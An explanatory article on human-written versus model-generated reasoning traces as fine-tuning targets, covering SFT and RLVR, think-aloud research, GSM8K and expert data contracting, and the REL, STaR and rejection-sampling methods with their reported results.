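# Human-written and model-generated reasoning traces as training targets

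## What is a reasoning trace, and how does a model learn from one?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought; "rationale" and "scratchpad" are older names for much the same thing. For a mathematics problem, the trace contains equations, partial results, and sometimes a false start. Models that write long traces before answering are called reasoning models. They learn to do this in training, partly by imitating existing traces, which may come from people or from models.

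The software developer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, describes a reasoning trace as ordinary text written in a scratchpad before the answer, with special markers to show where the scratchpad starts and stops. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leave the trace visible, while companies with closed models usually hide it. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it said that users would see only a model-written summary.

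A small counting problem shows how much two traces for the same question can differ. How many two-digit positive integers leave remainder 2 when divided by 8? A textbook might answer like this:

> Write each number as 8k + 2. From 10 ≤ 8k + 2 ≤ 99 we get 1 ≤ k ≤ 12, so there are 12 such numbers.

Somebody working the problem out for the first time, or a reasoning model, might write this instead:

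1. The numbers have the form 8k + 2.
2. k runs from 0 to 12.
3. So there are 13.
4. Wait, k = 0 gives 2, which has one digit, so k starts at 1.
5. So there are 12.

Both texts end with the right answer. The second also contains a wrong range, a wrong total that follows from it, and a correction. Either could be a training target, the text whose tokens a model learns to predict.

### Learning by imitation

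Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To sample a trace, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

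Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned next-token prediction from a very large body of text and continues the same exercise on a smaller set of questions with target texts. If x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the target and θ stands for the model's parameters, the loss for one example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

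The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct next token. It is zero only if the model gives every target token probability 1. An optimiser changes θ in many small steps that lower the loss across the training set. The sum excludes the question's tokens. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mask them out so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict users' queries.

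For reasoning, the usual target is the trace with the answer attached to its end, which is how Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, define chain-of-thought fine-tuning. With c for the trace and a for the answer, the loss then splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x) \;-\; \log P_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The first part nearly always has far more terms. If a trace runs to 1,000 tokens and the answer to five, more than 99% of the terms come from the trace. SFT on such data therefore teaches a way of writing far more than it teaches answers. The formula also has no term for whether a step is true. Fine-tuning on the five-step trace above raises the probability of "13" in step 3 by the same mechanism as that of "wait" in step 4.

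In the second part of the loss, the model predicts the answer with the working already in its context, which is why a trace is useful. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family on grade-school math problems with written solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. A model of the same size fine-tuned to give the answer directly solved 5.2%. The comparison removes the steps from both the training text and the model's output, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from each change.

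Perplexity expresses the same loss as a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, exp(L/T). Suppose the target is "So there are 12", that each word is one token, and that some model gives the four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| there | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| are | 0.8 | 0.223 |
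| 12 | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The total loss is 4.605, the average per token is 1.151, and the perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over roughly three tokens at every position would score the same. Half of the loss comes from the token "12". If good working before this sentence raised the probability of "12" to 0.9, the total loss would fall to 2.408 and the perplexity to about 1.83.

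Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a phrase that is probable under one model may be improbable under another. A trace that a model sampled itself tends to have low perplexity under that model, because sampling mostly picks probable tokens. The size of the training signal also depends on these probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a target token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the token's current probability. This is −0.9 for "12" in the table but only −0.2 for "are". Improbable tokens therefore produce a larger signal, whether they are improbable because the argument is better or because the phrasing is unfamiliar.

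### Who writes the traces, and in what form

Traces have three sorts of writer. A person may write one. A self-generated trace comes from the model that will train on it, or from an earlier version of that model. A distilled trace comes from another model, usually a stronger one, which goes by the name of teacher. ("Distillation" also has an older and narrower sense, which Lambert keeps apart: there the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over many possible next tokens, and not just the text that came out.)

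Traces also differ in form. A finished solution, like the textbook lines above, is written for readers and normally leaves out the search that led to it, while a think-aloud trace records that search. Psychologists have long collected think-aloud traces by asking people to voice their thoughts while they solve a task. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 640 people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They explain that large collections have been rare because transcribing and annotating speech by hand takes a lot of work.

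Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey, distinguishes these from the older, short chains by their greater depth, exploration of alternatives and reflection on earlier steps. Two behaviours matter most for what follows. Backtracking means giving up a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. Self-correction means noticing an error earlier in the same trace and repairing it, as in step 4 of the remainder trace, which goes back to the range of k. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models generating a solution had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", and that a solution which went wrong soon became unrecoverable. This is no longer true, mainly because models now write long chains of thought.

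The forms differ greatly in length, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different problems and use different units. The human rationales in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which are finished solutions to algebra problems, average about 106 tokens. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 236 people thinking aloud on problems that need no special expertise, and the 1,346 usable transcripts have a median length of 326 words. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training lengthened the model's responses from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

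Human data has mostly consisted of finished solutions and recent model data of long chains of thought, though a person can write down every wrong turn and a model can produce a two-line textbook proof. An experiment that compares "human" with "model" traces may therefore be comparing short, polished text with long, exploratory text.

### Learning from a check on the answer

SFT needs a target text for every question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check answers. The model samples several attempts at a question, a program checks each final answer against the known one (or, for code, runs tests), and the optimiser makes the successful attempts more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the check as a function that returns a reward r of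 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward, and the direction in which it moves the parameters is the average, over the model's own attempts y, of

$$r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This log-probability is the same quantity as in the SFT loss, so the simplest form of RLVR trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, with new attempts sampled as the model changes. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out this connection early on. Algorithms used in practice add refinements, and they generally also lower the probability of failed attempts.

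Checking only the final answer does not test the steps. A trace on the remainder problem could wrongly let k run from 0 to 12 and then miscount those thirteen values as twelve. The two errors cancel, so the answer is correct and the reward is 1. Cobbe and colleagues encountered such cases when they labelled solutions by their answers alone, and this is one reason some researchers collect judgements on individual steps.

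Because sampling is random, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right; pass@1 is plain average accuracy. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

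The fraction is the probability that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 3 are right, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which uses the observed accuracy, gives 0.83, and on average its estimates are too low. The samples must be independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition because evaluators sometimes use the number of test cases as n.

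Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models beat their base models at k = 1, but that the base models caught up and passed them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. A gain in pass@1 may therefore mean only that a model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Because a model can reach correct answers by luck when k is large, the team also read the traces for the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one trace with sound reasoning.

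### From human rationales to reasoning models

The first large collections of traces came from people. In 2017 *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* introduced AQuA-RAT, about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written justifications. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, has 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions explained in the problem writers' own words. Such writing is expensive, and in 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had a model write its own rationales and trained it on those that reached the right answer. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to refine its chain of thought. Four months later *DeepSeek-R1* described a first-stage model that learned from rewards alone, without human-written traces, and smaller models that learned from the larger one's traces. By 2026, according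 to Lambert, the core step in making a reasoning model was usually either a large reinforcement-learning run or large-scale fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained that way.

Human writing is thus no longer the default source of traces, though cost alone could explain much of that change. Whether model-written traces also teach better is a separate question, and most of the published experiments on it use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and math problems whose answers a program can check. Even on these problems, a correct final answer is little evidence that a trace is good to imitate. The textbook solution and the five-step trace both end at 12, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of texts like the first will write differently, and perhaps reason differently, from one fine-tuned on thousands like the second.

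## How are human-written traces produced, and what do they leave out?

People usually write a solution after they have solved the problem. The textbook answer to the remainder problem gives the range 1 ≤ k ≤ 12 but doesn't show whether its writer first tried k = 0. It also skips the algebra that leads from 10 ≤ 8k + 2 ≤ 99 to that range, because a reader can work it out. Both omissions suit a text meant to convince someone quickly that the answer is 12. The Nvidia paper *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) points out that such write-ups often put a conclusion before the steps that support it.

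On easy problems this hardly matters. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that textbook solutions in high-school algebra do follow the procedure by which people find them, so a student or a model that imitates the steps in order will get to an answer. For hard problems they describe the origin of a solution differently:

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

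Here q is the question, s₁ to s_n are the written steps, a is the answer, and z₁ to z_K are the thoughts that came before the write-up. Published solutions contain only q, the steps and a. To predict s₁ well, a model trained on them must do all the reasoning in z₁ to z_K at once, because the first step of a difficult proof often makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest.

Xiang and colleagues take their example from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Take a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one point rotates clockwise until it meets a second point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes only a few sentences. Start with a line that has half of the points on each side. The split stays the same when the pivot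 changes, and in half a turn the line takes every direction, so at some moment it coincides with the halving line through any other given point. According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried convex hulls or graph theory without success, and only a handful of more than 600 solved the problem, after a lot of geometric experiment. The solution is easy to find online, but there is almost no discussion of why convex hulls fail. The version in their paper even omits why the split stays the same when the pivot changes, on which the whole proof depends.

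This theory about where written solutions come from doesn't establish that a model would learn more from a text with the z's put back in. Somebody would also have to obtain the z's before putting them back.

### What people can say about their own thinking

The obvious way to obtain human-written traces is to record people while they work. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the standard account of what such recordings can contain, uses a simple model of memory in which a person attends to only a few items at a time, perhaps four, and holds them in short-term memory. People who think aloud put some of these items into words, but they cannot report what never enters short-term memory.

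Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 mentally holds several numbers in short-term memory, including the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and could say any of them aloud. When the same person adds 3 and 4, there are no intermediate steps to report, because the sum comes straight from long-term memory. With practice, more tasks become like the addition. Ericsson and Simon estimate that a process typically speeds up about tenfold as it becomes automatic, and its intermediate results then stop passing through short-term memory. This is a problem for anyone buying expert reasoning, because experts can report the least about the steps they do best.

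Practice also changes what people talk about. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, had 189 people think aloud while working on five matchstick-equation puzzles. Participants whose five puzzles all needed the same trick improved faster than the others and were more likely to name the kind of problem they faced. An expert's trace may consist largely of such labels, which help only readers who already know the method behind them.

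Reports given afterwards are less reliable, because the person has to retrieve the steps from long-term memory and may fill gaps with general knowledge of how one ought to do such a task. Ericsson and Simon therefore trust a spontaneous "I was first trying to get X" far more than a "yes" when asked whether X was a subgoal, since a person can say "yes" without remembering anything. They also distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. Explaining a step requires a person to attend to reasons that would not otherwise have come up, which changes their thinking. A contractor who writes a solution with remarks about motivation is explaining, usually after the fact.

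Experiments mostly support this theory. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of task, which they did sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Talking lowered accuracy at adding three-digit numbers by 14 percentage points, which the theory allows for because that task already fills short-term memory. It also raised accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 points, which the theory does not predict. Accuracy on anagrams and visual patterns did not change reliably. Reports collected afterwards contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) likewise found that people reveal more of the steps in a decision while they are making it than afterwards.

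Wurgaft and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. In their Game of 24 experiment, people who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for a silent control group, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud added about seven seconds per problem. Distortions of this size are tolerable in training data.

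Silence is a bigger problem. Software prompted participants to say more whenever a 20-second stretch was too quiet, but 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the task. Wurgaft and colleagues warn that the remaining transcripts may also leave out some of what people considered. People who failed a problem tried more operations than people who solved it, so a developer who kept only the recordings with correct answers would discard much of the search.

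The recordings were cheap. Participants earned $6.35 plus ten cents per solved problem, so base pay for all 640 was about $4,100, less than a dollar for each of the 4,947 usable trials. Human coders would have needed an estimated 816 hours to turn the transcripts into diagrams of each person's search. A language model did it in under two hours for $74, though somewhat less reliably. But the Game of 24 needs only arithmetic, and recording olympiad mathematicians would cost more.

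### How OpenAI commissioned the GSM8K solutions

When OpenAI built GSM8K in 2021, it asked contractors for explanations rather than records of their thinking. It hired freelancers on Upwork for the first thousand problems and the data-labelling company Surge AI for the rest. Cobbe and colleagues do not report what the contractors earned. The contractors received seed questions generated by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they could use, change or ignore. OpenAI told them to make their solutions as descriptive as possible and not to reuse settings or templates, and it gave them feedback based on a measure of how similar their problems were.

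Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those where the final answers disagreed. A second, smaller round also compared only final answers, and 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that the same share of problems has serious errors or ambiguities, and add that more may have subtle ones.

GSM8K was careful work by the standards of its time. Cobbe and colleagues describe the quality control of the older AQuA-RAT solutions as poor, and report inconsistencies in around 30% of a later dataset meant to correct part of AQuA-RAT. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all, so the writers probably had few abandoned attempts to leave out. Humans did not write everything in the dataset, however. Besides the machine-generated seed questions,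 it contains annotations, inserted by a program and a fine-tuned model, that let the trained model call a calculator in the middle of a solution.

### Who writes expert data now, and at what price

Since then the work has moved from grade-school math to the professions. A program can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature in The Verge. Another Verge feature, *Feeding the machine* (December 2025), put the labs' spending on training data at more than $10 billion that year, nearly all of it from about five companies. That figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders, and good statistics do not exist.

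The best-documented supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) also names Meta as a client. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that draws on Mercor's own pages and advertisements, gives the fullest pay figures.

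| Work | US dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, Mercor | 110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance experts, Mercor | 60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers, Mercor | 60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets, Mercor | up to 150 | Mint |
| Average at Mercor | 111 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer, all companies | 31 | Dagens PS |

Median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at Surge AI, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* as of 4 December 2026.

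Much of this money buys questions, answers and grading criteria rather than reasoning traces in any strict sense. 凤凰网 follows a laid-off content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. Managers called the developer only "the client" and cancelled the project within days of her arrival. Dagens PS describes experts who write medical cases, legal questions and math problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Such problems are becoming difficult to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, builds problems he believes no model will solve for two years, and has watched the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an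 hour.

Like a textbook proof, an ideal answer shows the finished work an expert would hand to a client but omits the reasoning that produced it. A list of criteria captures some expert judgement, but it suits grading better than imitation. Expert work is also expensive at scale. At Mercor's average rate, a three-hour task costs $333 in wages, and 10,000 such tasks cost over $3 million.

People may not write everything that developers buy as human work. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI this way.

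### REL: one hundred spoken solutions

The most direct published attempt to capture the thinking that finished solutions leave out is Simonds and Lau's *REL*, from December 2024, three months after o1 appeared. Simonds and Lau (2024) suspected that other models didn't explore and check as o1 did because they had trained on finished solutions. They made 100 "worked solutions" to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that requires much ingenuity but little advanced technique.

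Solvers first talked through each problem while software transcribed their speech. In one transcript, the solver has to find the probability that a frog lands on pad 7 of a row of lily pads labeled "1, 2, 3, …" if it starts on pad 1 and jumps one or two pads at a time. The solver takes the labels to mean there are only three pads, notices that the frog would soon have nowhere to go, and corrects the reading. The solver then thinks the problem looks like a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, and wonders whether there is an easier way. An official solution would leave all of this out. Even with this method, Simonds and Lau report that participants often struggled to put their implicit steps into words, much as the psychology suggests they would.

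After some manual cleaning, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded the transcript. The prompt called for brainstorming, frequent checks and visible dead ends, while keeping the solver's general path. If the solver had got the problem wrong, the model kept the faulty reasoning, added a line saying there was a mistake, and continued with reasoning from the official solution. Its instructions were not to acknowledge having that solution, so some of the error discoveries in this dataset are staged. If a solution was correct but lacked detail, the model added other known solutions as extra checks.

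In the last stage, a human editor joined several model outputs into one text and added real checks, because the models' reflections looked like checks but often verified nothing.

Simonds and Lau then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on different kinds of solution:

| Training data for GPT-4o mini | Accuracy on AIME problems |
|---|---|
| None | 6.66% |
| Up to 1,000 official AIME solutions | 4–6% |
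| 100 worked solutions | 18.89% |

With more official solutions, the model's answers became shorter, and the two researchers suspect this is why its accuracy fell. The worked solutions instead lengthened the average answer from 826 tokens to 2,152. With ten examples or fewer, the model only wrote longer answers. It started to brainstorm and backtrack only after 50 to 100 examples.

Mistakes in the data did not all have the same effect. In preliminary experiments, training on worked solutions that contained the solver's algebra slips made the model worse, and it began to make errors in calculations it had previously got right. One would expect this, because the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce the slips along with the rest of the text. Simonds and Lau give no numbers for the effect. They removed the slips but kept wrong approaches that the text later corrects.

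REL stands for Reasoning Enhancement Loop, a procedure for making more such data without a human solver. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the 100 worked solutions, attempts new problems. When an attempt fails, a second copy of GPT-4o, which has the official solution, hints at where it went wrong. The first model keeps its earlier working, notes the error and continues. After two failed hints, it receives the full solution and writes it into the trace as if it had found the solution itself. Each round adds 100 traces to the training set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 22.22% with the human-derived data, and to 27.78% after three rounds of the loop, compared with 44.6% for o1. The loop made traces longer and added checks, but it didn't add new strategies. Models tried a simpler version of a problem, or used trial and error, only if the original human demonstrations included those strategies.

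It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from human thinking. The paper refers to graduate-level mathematics students and human editors, but a footnote identifies the annotator as the first author, so the strategies the models learned may be largely one person's. GPT-4o mini also helped write the traces it was then trained on, and the traces differ from the official solutions in length, wording and amount of exploration all at once.

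The test was also small. Simonds and Lau describe three runs over the 30 questions of AIME 2024, or 90 attempts. The untrained model's 6.66% therefore represents 6 correct answers, and 18.89% represents 17. If all 90 attempts were independent, this gap of 11 would be about 2.5 standard errors, but repeated runs over the same questions provide less information than independent attempts. GPT-4o's starting score of 12.0% does not match any number of correct answers out of 90, so it must come from a different measurement, which makes the gain over it less certain.

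The paper is also inconsistent about which problems were used for testing. The method section says that the human data came from AIME 2023 and earlier and that AIME 2024 was the test set. The results section says that the comparison between official and worked solutions used problems from 2023 and earlier, the same years that supplied the training data. If that is right, the model may have been trained on some of the test problems. The scores are consistent with three runs over 30 questions, but AIME 2023 and AIME 2024 each had 30 questions, so the scores don't show which was used. The list of contributions also reports an "18.9% improvement" on AIME 2024, but 18.9% is the final score and the improvement is 12.2 points.

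Simonds and Lau first tried to get exploratory traces by prompting alone. When that failed, they concluded that the human recordings were necessary. That may well have been true for prompting the models of late 2024, but a month later the first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1* produced such traces without human recordings.

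## How are model-generated traces produced and filtered?

Developers can get reasoning traces without asking anybody to write them. They sample attempts from a model and throw away those that end in a wrong answer. This is rejection sampling, and it needs only questions with known answers and a model that gets some of them right. Lambert divides the procedure into generating, scoring and fine-tuning. For reasoning traces it usually goes like this:

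1. Sample k traces for each question. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.
2. Compare each final answer with the known one, and discard the traces that disagree.
3. Remove near-copies.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining traces with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. Sample again from the improved model and repeat.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the remainder problem, whose answer is 12.

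| Sample | Working | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers 8k + 2, with k from 1 to 12 | 12 | Keep |
| B | Same equations as A in other words | 12 | Discard as a copy |
| C | Lists 10, 18, 26 and so on up to 98, then counts | 12 | Keep |
| D | k from 0 to 12 | 13 | Discard as wrong |
| E | k from 0 to 12, then a miscount of the thirteen values | 12 | Keep |

Sample E passes the filter by luck. The filter discards all of sample D, although its algebra is right and only the lower limit is wrong. A trace in which the model first wrote 13 and then corrected it would pass with the wrong total still in it.

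### Why this is a simple form of reinforcement learning

The simplest form of RLVR imitates the model's own successful attempts, and so does fine-tuning on the surviving traces. A short derivation shows that, at the model that produced the samples, the two are the same step. With r(y) for the 0-or-1 reward of trace y, the model's average reward on question x is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

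where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. The reward does not depend on θ, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over the model's own attempts, so k samples are enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,:\,r(y_i)=1} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

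Failed attempts have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the sum. Apart from the factor 1/k, the remaining sum is the direction in which SFT on the successful traces moves the parameters. Methods that follow this gradient are called policy gradient methods, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts.

The equality holds for only one step, because after that the parameters have changed while the traces still come from the old model. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. Plain rejection sampling has no such correction. Removing duplicates also breaks the equality, since a policy gradient counts a solution every time the model generates it. So does taking traces from a teacher, because the student didn't generate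 them. Using a teacher is still common. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes sampling perhaps ten responses per question from a teacher such as GPT-4, applying the same answer check, and adding the responses that pass to the training set.

It also helps to ask where the process would end if SFT fitted the surviving traces perfectly. With p for the old model's success rate on the question and no removal of duplicates, the new model would be

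$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, r(y)}{p}$$

Training only on solutions that pass an answer check eliminates wrong answers and makes every correct solution more probable by the same factor. If the old model wrote solutions like A twice as often as solutions like E, the new one will too. The check therefore cannot make good reasoning more probable relative to reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

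### How many traces survive, and how many of them are sound

Hard problems yield few traces. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance that 64 samples include at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{64} \approx 0.47$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts are more likely than not to yield no correct trace, and a developer would need 459 to be 99% sure of getting at least one. A problem the model solves half the time yields about 32 correct traces from 64 attempts, so without a limit per problem, the training set fills up with problems the model could already solve.

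Hard problems can also yield worse traces. Suppose 30% of attempts at a problem reach the right answer by valid reasoning, and another 5% reach it by invalid reasoning. The invalid share of the traces that pass is 0.05/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 14%. On a harder problem the two figures might be 1% and 2%, making the invalid share 0.02/0.03, or about 67%. Drawing more samples produces more traces of both kinds but doesn't change these shares.

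The two effects conflict when a developer tries to balance a dataset. With 100 easier problems, 100 harder ones and 64 samples per problem, a developer who keeps every passing trace gets about 2,240 from the easier problems and 192 from the harder ones, and 18% of the whole set is invalid. Keeping one random passing trace per problem gives the hard problems more weight, but raises the invalid share to 38%. A dataset's overall error rate can therefore be much lower than its error rate on the problems a model could learn the most from. The success rates in this example are invented, and experiments would have to show whether training on invalid traces harms a model.

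The answer format also matters, because a random guess is right one time in five on a question with five options but hardly ever on one that asks for a large number.

### STaR: giving the model the answer

*STaR* (2022) was an early method for repeatedly generating traces, filtering them, and training on those that remained. Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples (ten for the commonsense questions) and had it write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the rationales that led to correct answers, used the fine-tuned model to write new ones, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped improving. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. The method only approximates a policy gradient, partly because it takes several steps on the same batch of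 traces and partly because it uses the model's most probable output instead of a random sample.

The loop eventually stops adding problems to the training set, because a problem the model never solves never enters it. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a step they called rationalization. When the model failed, they showed it the question again with the right answer marked and asked for a rationale. In one of their prompt examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the new rationale ended in the marked answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided. Simonds and Lau later did much the same in REL, where they gave a failing model the official solution.

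| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J with STaR came close to the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was thirty times larger and had trained on answers alone. Rationalization improved results on CommonsenseQA and sped up learning on arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. It made little difference on GSM8K.

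On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided. Giving it the correct answer as a hint added another 8.5%, so it produced a passing rationale for only about two in five of the remaining questions. On GSM8K, hints added 0.5% of the training set, or about 37 problems. A model of that size often could not connect a multi-step problem to its answer even when it was given the answer.

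A more basic worry about rationalization is that a right answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning when the model has just read it than when the model had to find it. Given the answer, the model samples from P(trace | question, answer) instead of P(trace | question), and the traces that are likely under the first distribution may include arguments that nobody would think of without already knowing the answer.

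Zelikman and colleagues still found plenty of poor reasoning behind right answers. In one common pattern on CommonsenseQA, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, asserted without argument that one option had it, and chose that option. They also tried replacing hints with sampling at higher temperatures. This consistently produced worse models, which they attributed to an increase in right answers reached through wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the model's working eventually became meaningless.

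Zelikman and colleagues ran one small comparison with human writing. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly, and were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones. The human rationales came from an earlier crowdsourced dataset. The researchers think the result has more to do with how hard it is to get good explanations from paid contributors, and they do not conclude that GPT-J reasoned as well as people.

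STaR is still used as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) treats it as the typical method that prioritizes accuracy, often making calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right) much worse. This may happen because every trace in the training set ends in a correct answer, so there are no examples in which doubt would have been appropriate.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: many solutions to the same problem

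While STaR used the loop to reach new problems, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran it once to get more solutions to existing problems. They note that a good student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day, but that inventing varied new problems is hard.

One team first fine-tuned models of the LLaMA family on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Each model then wrote 100 attempts at every training question. A program discarded attempts with a wrong final answer or any wrong calculation. Of the rest, the team kept one for each distinct list of equations. Order counted, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 were different solutions. Finally, the team added the selected attempts to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on both.

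| Model | Human solutions only | Human and sampled solutions | Correct attempts per 100 | Distinct solutions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model got the most answers right but did not improve. Nearly all its attempts repeated the same few solutions, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training questions. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions to 4.77, but they did not search further because sampling from a model that large was slow.

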